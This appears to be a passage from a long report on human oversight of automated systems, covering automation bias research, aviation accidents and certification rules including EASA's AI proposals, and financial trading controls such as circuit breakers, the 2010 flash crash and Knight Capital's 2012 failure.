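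The average review time needed to catch one error is the review time per case divided by the error rate and by the share of errors caught. If the system improves to make a tenth as many errors, the overseer therefore spends ten times as long on review for each error caught, even if they catch the same share as before. Since people are worse at detecting rare signals, the last column shows the review time per error caught if the overseer catches only a quarter of errors.

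| System's error rate | Errors per year | Hours per catch, half caught | Hours per catch, a quarter caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 500 | 7 | 13 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 67 | 133 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 667 | 1,333 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 6,667 | 13,333 |

If the machine makes one error in 100,000 cases, the overseer who catches half of the errors works for four years per catch. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the error. At $40 an hour, a catch in the original example costs about $2,700, which is a small amount to pay to prevent a false fraud accusation but far too much to prevent a misrouted parcel. A catch can also be worth more if it reveals a fault that affects many other cases.

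Overseers also make errors. If this overseer wrongly overturns one in 200 correct decisions, they add about 250 errors a year while correcting 25. The review reduces the total number of errors only if the overseer wrongly overturns fewer than about one in 2,000 correct decisions. If the system improves to one error in 10,000 decisions, that limit falls to one in 20,000.

Selective review can reduce the time spent per error caught. Suppose the organisation can pick out a tenth of the cases that contains 40 of the 50 errors. The overseer then spends 167 hours and, at the same rate of success, catches 20 errors, or about one every eight hours. Errors now turn up once in 125 cases, which should also make them easier to notice. But nobody looks at the other ten errors, which are likely to be the ones that gave no sign of trouble. Bainbridge described the same difficulty with alarms. A person cannot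 watch everything, so an automatic system must direct their attention, and then somebody has to notice when that system fails.

### Do training, displays and forced engagement help?

Engineers and managers usually reply that these problems come from poor preparation or design. The early studies give this view some support, but not enough to establish it.

Skitka's NASA report describes a test of several remedies on 144 students, working alone or in pairs. Some received the usual training, some were told that they must verify every instruction from the aid, and some also received an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The group given the explanation followed an average of 2.6 of the aid's six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for the group with the usual training, but the explanation did not reduce omission errors. Neither the order to verify nor adding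 the word "Verify" to each on-screen message had a significant effect. A second crew member made no difference either, although the experimenters had also given the co-pilots multiplication problems to do.

Knowing about the bias thus made people somewhat more careful when the aid showed a message, but gave them no cue to check when it showed none. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, in experts or novices.

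It is also hard to train operators to take over. Bainbridge recommended simulators, or a short period of hands-on control in every shift, but nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. Trainers can teach general strategies for unfamiliar situations, but companies more often teach operators to follow written procedures and then rely on their judgment when the procedures don't cover a situation. The most successful systems may need the largest investment in training, because they rarely need intervention and so give operators little practice.

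Better displays improve detection. The National Academies cite experiments in which people noticed more signals when the signals were stronger or lasted longer. In another experiment they cite, making the sounds louder halfway through a watch raised detection for the rest of it. But a designer can highlight only faults that the system can recognise, and the system can usually raise the alarm for those itself. Bainbridge added that a display ideal for normal conditions may disguise the start of abnormal ones. She also suspected that operators would learn less about a process if its display never made them think.

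Forcing operators to engage has a mixed record. The traditional method was to make them keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Artificial failures would keep operators watching, but they might stop trusting the system. In one study Bainbridge describes, operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer's decisions too.

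In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues discuss a more flexible proposal called adaptive automation, in which tasks pass between person and machine as conditions change. Its advocates hoped to keep the benefits of automation while limiting the loss of awareness and manual ability. But people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling, and they must always know which tasks the computer is handling.

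Accountability seems to reduce errors only when people feel accountable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some airline pilots in a simulator that they would be accountable for their performance, but this did not significantly change their errors. Pilots who reported feeling accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. That finding came from a later analysis of the data, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

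Rest is a better-supported remedy for fading attention than any of these. Besides Mackworth's half-hour break, *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which thirty-second pauses every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Mackworth also found that a telephone message urging people to try harder sharply improved their performance, while telling them in advance to be on high alert at a certain point had no effect. The interruption may have mattered more than the encouragement. However, breaks only return watchers to their starting level and don't restore lost skill.

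Bainbridge advised shutting a process down automatically where stopping it is simple and cheap. If the process can safely run on for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is wrong. For failures that unfold within seconds, she ruled out relying on the operator and called for a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she concluded that they should not build the process.

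## How did aviation divide authority between pilots and automation?

Aviation law gives the pilot final authority over the aircraft and regulates the equipment so that the pilot can exercise it. The pilot's legal authority is much older than the cockpit computer. Engineers and regulators worked out the equipment requirements over decades, often after accidents. The collision at Überlingen in 2002, the loss of Air France 447 in 2009 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 each exposed a different gap between pilots' authority and their ability to exercise it.

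### The captain's authority

Every flight has a pilot in command, who on an airliner is the captain. In US law, the eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes this person directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break the flight rules as far as the emergency requires, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can then demand a written report. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets worldwide standards, has a similar rule. Annex 2 to its founding convention gives the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft and allows departures from the rules of the air when safety makes them absolutely necessary.

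AOPA, an association of American private pilots, compares the power of the pilot in command to that of a ship's captain in the days of sail. It also points out that the legal definition requires the pilot in command to hold the right certificate and ratings for the flight. It is therefore clear before any emergency who will decide, and that person has passed tests for that kind of aircraft.

But a pilot's legal right to overrule an autopilot is of little use if the autopilot does not disengage or the pilot cannot tell what it is doing.

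### An autopilot that lets go

Before an airline can use a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer must show the regulator that the design meets safety standards. The eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* requires airliners to have a quick-disconnect control for the autopilot on both control wheels, so either pilot can switch it off without letting go. The design must also ensure that a pilot who pushes against the autopilot without disconnecting it does not create a hazard. In 1994 a China Airlines Airbus crashed at Nagoya, killing 264 people, after the first officer pushed the nose down while the autopilot, which was set to climb, trimmed it up. For small aeroplanes, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) let manufacturers omit the disconnect button if the autopilot was weak enough for one pilot to overpower.

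The crew must also be able to see which mode the autopilot is in. For example, it has separate modes for climbing to an altitude and holding it, and changes between them by itself. The 1978 text in the FAA's *FAR Part 25 Sec. 25.1329* (2022) already required a mode display for autopilots connected to navigation equipment. It did not accept the position of the selector switch, which shows what the pilot selected and may differ from what the autopilot is doing. The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) rewrote the rule for new designs and significant changes to old ones. Displays must now also show modes that are waiting to take effect and changes from one mode to another.

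The eCFR's *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, a broader rule from 2013, covers all equipment the crew operates from their seats. The equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously, and its design must let trained pilots intervene in a way that suits the task. As far as practicable, it must also help them manage mistakes they can reasonably be expected to make with it. The rule does not cover recklessness, malice or poor manual flying. Its aim is to minimise errors caused by the design, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew*.

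These rules require the manufacturer to build a machine that a person can supervise. Under § 25.1329, a malfunctioning autopilot may not push the aircraft dangerously off course, assuming that the pilot starts to correct the problem "within a reasonable period of time". The regulator's approval of the machine therefore depends partly on an assumption about how the pilot will respond.

### Keeping the real pilot close to the imagined one

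Licences, training and crew rules are meant to make real pilots resemble that imagined one. A licence shows that someone can fly and knows the rules. For large aircraft and jets, a pilot also needs a type rating, which requires training and a test on that particular model. This gives the overseer specific knowledge of the machine. An Airbus captain needs another type rating before taking over a Boeing.

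Skills fade, so airlines must retrain and test pilots regularly, usually every six to twelve months. Simulators, which Bainbridge also recommended, let pilots practise handling engine fires and other failures that most will never face on a real flight.

European and American rules require at least two pilots on large airliners. One flies or manages the autopilot while the other monitors, cross-checks and handles the radio. Skitka's experiments with paired crews give reason to doubt that two people catch many more automation errors than one, but the second pilot is also there to take over if the other falls ill.

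Incident reporting adds oversight by institutions. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system in the United States through which crews report mistakes and near misses, and the FAA usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A pilot who corrects a confusing autopilot mode helps only that flight, but many similar reports can get the display changed. However, this process can be too slow to prevent another accident. In January 2001 two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people aboard nearly collided after a trainee controller contradicted an automatic collision warning (Albright, 2012, *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*). Japan's investigators published their report eleven days after the same kind of conflict had led to a collision that killed 71 people over Germany.

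### Überlingen: two orders at once

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 carrying many schoolchildren were converging at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen. The controller in Zurich responsible for both planes was working alone while a colleague rested. His employer had tolerated this practice for years, according to the official German report, the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend.

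Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). When two aircraft get too close, their TCAS units coordinate by radio so that one crew hears an order to climb and the other an order to descend. The pilots carry out this order, called a resolution advisory, by hand.

Seven seconds after the controller spoke, TCAS issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain, alone at the controls because the copilot had gone to the lavatory, disconnected the autopilot about two seconds later and began to descend. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller's instruction, so both aircraft descended. The Boeing's crew told Zurich about their TCAS descent thirteen seconds before the impact. According to *T154 / B752, en-route, Uberlingen Germany, 2002*, the Tupolev's crew never reported their own advisory, and TCAS instructed them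 to climb faster eight seconds before the impact. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the first advisories, and nobody survived.

Nobody had clearly settled whether pilots should follow the on-board system or the air traffic controller when their orders conflicted. DW reported that European officials read the international rules as obliging pilots to obey the system, while Russian officials expected their crews to consider both orders and decide for themselves. The BFU found the regulations and manuals incomplete and partly contradictory. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* notes that the system's pilot guide called it a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could take to mean that the controller had priority.

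TCAS relies on each crew responding as the other aircraft's equipment predicts. The Tupolev crew instead used their judgement to choose between a machine's recommendation and a human's instruction, which sounds like good human oversight but undermines that coordination. A controller's information is also several seconds old and does not include the advisories. FlightGlobal quotes the BFU's conclusion that the design requires crews to follow an advisory, even if that means disobeying a controller.

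In November 2003, MiGFlug reports, ICAO amended its rules to give collision-avoidance advisories precedence over an air traffic controller's instructions. Pilots may depart from an advisory only for safety reasons. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, told FlightGlobal that advisories override everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. The captain therefore keeps final authority, but is normally expected to follow the advisory for the half a minute or so that it applies.

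Under the amended rule, the computer decides and the pilot steers. This does not fit Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, in which a computer that chooses an action generally also carries it out. Airbus later offered an autopilot mode that flies the advisory itself, which removes the slow and fallible step of manual steering and leaves the pilots to monitor.

### Air France 447: a sudden handover

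On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing 228 people. The French investigation bureau, the BEA, found in its 2012 final report that ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended. An alarm sounded at once, as § 25.1329 requires after disengagement, but the crew had no warning beforehand.

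The captain had left for his rest period, so two copilots were in the cockpit. The flight controls had switched to a mode without their normal stall protection. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled (its wings no longer produced enough lift). The airspeed readings were inconsistent for less than a minute, but the crew never recovered from the stall. The aircraft hit the water about four minutes and twenty seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

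The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds without either copilot mentioning it. It then became misleading, because the computer treated its data as invalid when the measured speed fell very low, and silenced the warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection and had to interpret the instruments without having seen how their readings had changed.

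In the Air France 447 accident, unlike at Überlingen, everyone knew who was in charge. The pilots had full authority and working controls but did not understand the situation. The BEA found that the copilots had received no high-altitude training in manual flying or in handling unreliable airspeed. Other crews had kept control after similar airspeed failures, so the handover from the autopilot was survivable. The accident still fits Bainbridge's ironies of automation.

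### The 737 MAX: an assumed reaction

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains how it worked. MCAS operated only in manual flight with the flaps up. If a sensor showed the nose at too steep an angle to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The pilots could reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS acted again five seconds later. MCAS used one of the aircraft's two such sensors at a time.

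On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, and the crew trimmed it back up. This happened more than twenty times over the next six minutes, but the crew did not fully counter the last few inputs. All 189 people aboard died. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had a similar false reading. Its crew did use the switches that cut power to the tail motor, but the aircraft was already so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling hard on the controls. The flight data suggest that they later restored the power. MCAS acted once more, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

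The pilots could override MCAS with the cut-out switches. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, another crew had the same fault, used the switches after several MCAS inputs and landed safely. The pilots' difficulty was recognising which emergency they were in.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the tail, take "immediate action" to relieve the forces on the controls and follow a memorised procedure. FAA guidance supported these assumptions. Boeing tested them by moving the tail in a simulator and watching how pilots responded, but it simulated only the movement, not the failed sensor that would cause it. In the accidents, the failed sensor also set off alerts about conflicting speed and altitude readings and a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The airline crews therefore had several problems to identify at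 once.

The guidance that the NTSB quotes does not specify a response time in seconds, but the House Transportation Committee's final report, published in September 2020, put the assumed time at four seconds. The report also revealed that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result "catastrophic". A single MCAS input lasted about ten seconds, so a pilot that slow would begin to respond only as the first input ended.

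Boeing assumed that pilots would respond promptly to an MCAS malfunction, so it classed the fault as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". US standards do not let a single failure cause a catastrophe, so a "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out a design in which one bad sensor could activate MCAS. In effect, Boeing relied on pilots instead of a second sensor. It had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and because the 737 MAX shared a type rating with the older 737, pilots could move to it after a short computer course with no simulator session.

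In September 2019 the NTSB found that all three Lion Air and Ethiopian crews had responded differently from what Boeing had assumed. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed in the NTSB announcement that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions. The board's seven recommendations to the FAA included checking pilot-response assumptions against the effects of all the alerts a failure can trigger, and giving crews diagnostic tools that show which problem matters most. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design Says NTSB* (2019) reports that the board also wanted more robust methods of validating such assumptions, since Boeing used the same ones for all its aircraft.

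The House Transportation Committee (2020) was already considering a change in the law when it published its preliminary findings that March. Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA often delegates approval work to manufacturers' employees, but it may no longer do so for critical design features until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about human behaviour itself. The Act did not set a new pilot response time to replace the four-second assumption.

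Congress also required that, starting two years later, newly certified airliners have an alerting system that helps crews sort urgent warnings from minor ones. The 737's older cockpit has no such central system. When the deadline arrived, Congress exempted the two MAX versions still awaiting approval, on condition that Boeing improve sensor monitoring and give pilots a way to silence false stall warnings from the stick shaker. These conditions were a reasonable response to the known fault, but the exemption gave up more general protection against unforeseen faults.

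The Act requires evidence for claims about how the pilot will react. Without that evidence, the pilot in command can be blamed for failures they had little control over, becoming what M.C. Elish calls a "liability sponge" or "moral crumple zone".

### Getting pilots to fly by hand

Regulators had begun to worry about pilots' manual flying skills before the MAX crashes. In January 2013 the FAA warned airlines that flight data showed an increase in errors when pilots flew by hand, and encouraged airlines to let crews fly manually more often when the workload was low. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, issued similar advice that year. Later in 2013 the FAA required airlines to train pilots to recover from full stalls, and gave the airlines until 2019 to comply.

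Giving pilots more manual flying is difficult. At normal cruising altitudes, where controllers separate aircraft by only 1,000 feet, pilots are expected under the rules to let the autopilot hold the altitude. They therefore get almost no practice in flight in the conditions that Air France 447's crew faced, and must get it in a simulator. Hand-flying a departure in clear weather maintains some of the same skills, but it takes attention away from monitoring, so airlines have to choose when to allow it.

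In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA still had no adequate way to know how often airline pilots flew manually or whether their training in monitoring was sufficient. Without that information, it is hard to say whether the advice changed much. In 2022 the FAA issued fuller guidance, which treats manual flying and managing automation as parts of one skill.

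### Would one pilot be enough?

Manufacturers have argued that better automation would let airlines fly with fewer pilots. Long flights now carry extra pilots so that two can always be at the controls while others rest. Under extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. Single-pilot operations, a more distant idea, would use only one pilot for the whole flight.

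EASA commissioned a study of whether the first idea could be as safe as current practice. Its researchers consulted manufacturers, held workshops and, in September 2024, tested pilots in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. According to EASA, the tests covered workload, situational awareness and decision-making, in normal flight and when systems failed.

The study concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that flying with one pilot is as safe as flying with two. EASA lists five main concerns: detecting that the lone pilot has become incapacitated, fatigue, grogginess after waking, the loss of cross-checks, and physiological needs such as going to the lavatory. The finding does not show that flying with one pilot is more dangerous, but it puts the burden of proof on those who want to remove a pilot.

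The accidents point in different directions on whether one pilot is enough. At Überlingen, the Boeing captain was briefly alone but followed the system's order within about two seconds, because it had already computed the correct response. On Air France 447, two pilots were awake at the controls and a third returned within two minutes, yet they could not diagnose the problem. A lone pilot would face the same confusion while waking a colleague who might be groggy. One pilot may be enough for failures that the automation can identify, but aviation most needs a second pilot for those it cannot.

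The European Cockpit Association, which represents European pilots, objects that the plans put economic gain ahead of safety. Pilots have jobs at stake, and manufacturers and airlines have money at stake, but the EASA study supports the association's concern about losing cross-checks. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that further work must wait for more research and new technology. EASA next plans to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the crew's alertness, and to try it first with two pilots. This would produce evidence about the equipment while keeping the second pilot as a safeguard.

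### EASA's proposals on AI

The certification rules assume that engineers can specify what a system should do and check that it does so. A machine-learning system instead gets much of its behaviour from data. In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, EASA (2026) warns that such systems can be sensitive to changed conditions and that operators may trust them too much or too little. It sorts aviation AI by its relation to the person using it:

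| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Assists a person with information or decisions |
| 2 | Takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07. They set general standards for systems that assist people or work alongside them, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the proposal limits how critical an AI system's function may be at first, and bars safety-related systems from learning while in use. Developers could still retrain a system, but would have to introduce the new version through a controlled and documented process. This also matters for human oversight, because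 a pilot's type rating means little if the machine's behaviour can change from one month to the next.

The proposal does not yet say how the standards would apply to cockpits, control towers or airports. A second proposal is meant to explain that. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the comment period on the first proposal had closed in March and the second was still to come.

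In June 2026, EASA released a draft of the third issue of its AI guidance, which for the first time covers Level 3 systems, where humans are less involved. At this level, the person may be at a remote location or absent during the operation (EASA, 2026). According to Halldale's article, people can override the AI's decisions at Level 3A but not at Level 3B. Level 3B would be a sharp change from letting pilots disconnect the autopilot with a button on the control wheel, but the draft is technical guidance and does not authorize anyone to fly such an aircraft.

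EASA writes that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask, among other questions, whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations, which the MAX's simulator tests failed to establish. Waller's presentation in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* also lists loss of skill among the risks that developers should assess.

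The European Cockpit Association wants a firmer limit. It told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers and warned against giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical settings. That position would rule out much of Level 2. Since 2003, however, pilots have had to follow TCAS when it conflicts with a human controller. TCAS uses fixed, published logic that engineers can test against a narrowly defined danger. The association's objection to "black box" systems is stronger for systems that lack such logic and can't be tested this way.

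## How did finance regulate trading that is too fast to check order by order?

A trading firm's computer can send thousands of orders in the time a person takes to recognise a warning, so nobody can approve each one. Financial regulators required automatic limits on what the computers may send. People set those limits, watch the totals and stop the trading when something goes wrong. Banking supervisors called for independent experts to examine the models behind loans and risk estimates, because those models stay in use long enough to be examined.

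### Circuit breakers after the 1987 crash

In the 1980s, "program trading" meant using a computer to buy or sell a basket of shares at once. One popular strategy, portfolio insurance, limited a fund's losses by selling stock-index futures (contracts whose value follows a share index) as the market fell. This made sense for a single fund, but many large funds followed similar formulas, so their selling pushed prices down, which triggered more selling. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, fell 22.6 percent.

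Economists dispute how much program trading contributed to the crash, since markets also fell steeply in countries that had little of it. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady gave portfolio insurance a large share of the blame. In January 1988 it recommended circuit breakers, which automatically pause trading after a large fall. The New York Stock Exchange adopted them that October. A 250-point fall in the Dow would halt trading for one hour, and a 400-point fall would halt it for two.

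Under current US rules, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 index pauses share trading for fifteen minutes, a 13 percent fall pauses it again, and a 20 percent fall ends trading for the day. Nobody has to decide that prices are wrong before a pause begins. The pause gives people time to find out why the market is falling, check their own systems and decide whether to buy.

The main objection to trading halts is that traders who see one coming may rush to sell before it. In January 2016 China introduced a pause when the market fell or rose 5 percent and a closure for the day at 7 percent. The market fell to both limits on the first day and again three days later, when trading lasted less than half an hour, and the regulator then suspended the rules. The limits were so close together that traders returning from the pause had good reason to sell before the market closed. In March 2020 the US market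 reached its 7 percent limit on four days but never its 13 percent limit. That is mildly encouraging, though nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the pauses.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

More than two decades after the 1987 crash, a single automated sale helped set off a much faster fall. Financial Planning's *Algorithm Set Off Flash Crash* reports that at 2:32 pm on 6 May 2010, the fund manager Waddell & Reed scheduled the sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already held. The firm could have given the sale to a broker or managed it itself. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that it instead chose an algorithm that sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

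If the market traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, the algorithm would aim to sell 900 in the next. If volume rose to 50,000, it would aim to sell 4,500, even if the price had dropped sharply. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell within seconds, bought many of the contracts and then passed them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume without adding lasting buyers, and the algorithm sold faster because its feedback loop, like that of the thermostat above the radiator, relied on the wrong measurement.

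*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reconstructs the afternoon. It was written by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading. At 2:45 pm an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to recover. The pause probably worked by interrupting the chain of automated selling while new buy orders arrived. Five seconds is too short for people to reassess a market, which is what the 1988 circuit breakers were meant to let them do.

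Individual shares kept falling. Many firms' trading systems had paused themselves so that staff could check what was happening. Pausing was prudent for each firm, but because so many paused at once, there were hardly any buyers left, and some shares in large companies sold for a cent. The staff who were checking also had out-of-date information. ForexLive (2010) reports that for more than five minutes from 2:44 pm, the New York Stock Exchange's quotes in 1,665 securities arrived at least 5 seconds late, and sometimes more than 20. Most prices recovered within about half an hour, and the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades.

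The market-wide circuit breakers did not halt trading, because the Dow fell just over 9 percent at its lowest point and the first threshold was then 10 percent. Regulators later lowered that threshold to 7 percent and added pauses for individual shares. Investigators took five years to uncover one contributing factor in a crash that had lasted minutes. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from home in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, which had added to the pressure on prices that day. He pleaded guilty the following year.

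### Checks before the order leaves

The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. Only certain brokers can send orders directly to an exchange, and some had been letting customers trade under the broker's identity without checking the orders first. A faulty program at a hedge fund could leave a broker owing money for trades it had never seen.

The rule requires the broker to run automatic checks before an order reaches the market. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the checks must be reasonably designed to stop orders that exceed a credit or capital threshold, either for one customer or for the broker as a whole. They must also be reasonably designed to stop erroneous orders, meaning those outside set limits on price or size and those that look like duplicates. For example, if a broker gives a fund a limit of $50 million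 and the fund already has $48 million in positions and open orders, the system blocks a new order for $3 million, even if the order is otherwise normal.

The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, so the fund cannot raise its own limit. The broker must also review the whole arrangement at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply. People therefore choose the $50 million limit before trading and review afterwards whether it was sensible. Both are forms of on-the-loop involvement, though nobody needs to be watching when a limit takes effect.

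### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

When Knight Capital's order router failed on 1 August 2012, the firm handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares and was already subject to the market access rule. The router, called SMARS, split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. Power Peg, an old function in the router, counted the shares bought or sold and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counting step elsewhere and did not retest Power Peg. Without that step, Power Peg would keep sending child orders after the parent order was filled.

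In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was to start on 1 August. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of Knight staff 97 emails that named SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30 am, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to find the fault. Nobody acted on the emails. Knight had not set them up as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived.

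After the market opened, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders, which produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning a net $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and had sold a net $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. Another part of its order system had detected that the customers' orders were complete but did not send this information to the router.

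Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but their monitoring tool, PMON, did not show the limits for each account, so they had to know them already. It also gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when volume was high. The positions were building up in an account that held trades from several sources, which made their origin hard to trace. The staff lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and poor vigilance does not explain what followed.

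Knight's staff also had no written procedure for such an emergency. The technology team looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused orders arriving there to activate Power Peg too. Staff could have disconnected the router at the start, but nobody had told them when to do so, and the SEC found that they needed clear guidance on this.

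### What a five-minute response costs

Knight lost about $460 million on positions it had built in 45 minutes, an average of about $170,000 a second. The table uses this average to estimate how much Knight would have lost if it had stopped the router sooner.

| Time until the router stops | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | $0.9 million |
| 1 minute | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million |
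| 15 minutes | $153 million |
| 45 minutes | $460 million |

Five minutes is a reasonable time for people to notice a problem, rule out a false alarm and find someone willing to disconnect a system that serves customers. A five-minute response would still have cost Knight about $51 million, more than four times the $12 million penalty that the SEC (2013) later announced. This estimate is rough because Knight's final loss depended on the prices at which it sold the shares, and the first minutes may have cost less than the average because the failed repair sent more orders into the faulty code. Responding within five minutes would also have saved about $400 million, which is a good reason to have someone ready to do so.

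Knight could not have checked the trades individually, because at two minutes each, 4 million trades would take one person about eighty years. An automatic limit could have stopped the router much sooner. The account where the positions gathered had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. At the average rate of about $2.5 million a second, the positions would have passed that limit within the first second. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router after about forty seconds.

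Knight had other safeguards. One kept order prices within 9.5 percent of the best price in the market, but the fault lay in the number of orders, and the limit did not apply to these 212 orders anyway. One of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. The firm therefore knew how to build such a control but had not applied it to the router. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used leftover test data to produce real quotes. It fixed that system without asking whether others could also send erroneous orders.

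The yearly certification did not expose any of this. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, but the rule requires a statement that the firm's controls do comply. The chief executive did not notice the difference, and eight senior employees had signed a report with a similar mistake. The SEC treated the wording as a violation in itself. The more serious fault was that the reviews behind the signature had never considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, so the certificate made a senior person answerable for the controls without showing whether they would work in that case.

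The Knight Capital case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the market access rule. The order gave other brokers an idea of which controls the SEC considered adequate. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* notes that these include ones that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

### The European rules and the kill function

The European Union regulates algorithmic trading through Article 17 of MiFID II, its 2014 directive on financial markets, which has applied since January 2018. The article requires firms to have resilient systems and suitable trading limits, and to test and monitor their algorithms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets out the details, several of which address the kinds of failure that occurred at Knight.

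A firm must test a new or substantially updated trading algorithm in an environment separate from live trading before using it. A person chosen by senior management must authorise the release. Before the algorithm starts trading, the firm sets limits on the number of instruments, orders and trading venues. It also records who made and who approved each material software change. Once a year, it must show that its systems can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

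The regulation exempts algorithms from testing if they only generate investment decisions that people then carry out manually. The Commission thus accepted a human in the loop as a substitute for a test. Given the research on automation bias, the person may not catch many bad recommendations, but entering orders by hand at least slows the process enough for others to notice a mistake.

The best-known requirement is the kill function, a control that immediately cancels a trading system's open orders. The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue, and must know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from. The kill function resembles the emergency stop on a machine, but it cannot reverse trades that have already happened. Knight's child orders executed so fast that cancelling the open ones would have achieved little unless somebody also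 stopped the router from sending more.

A less famous provision fits Knight's case better. Firms must count how many times an algorithm has repeated a strategy, and after a set number the system must disable itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on. In Baum and Laux's terms, this adds a gate to a process that normally runs without one, at the moment when something looks wrong. Firms must also have automatic limits on order prices, values and volumes, and on the number of messages their systems send.

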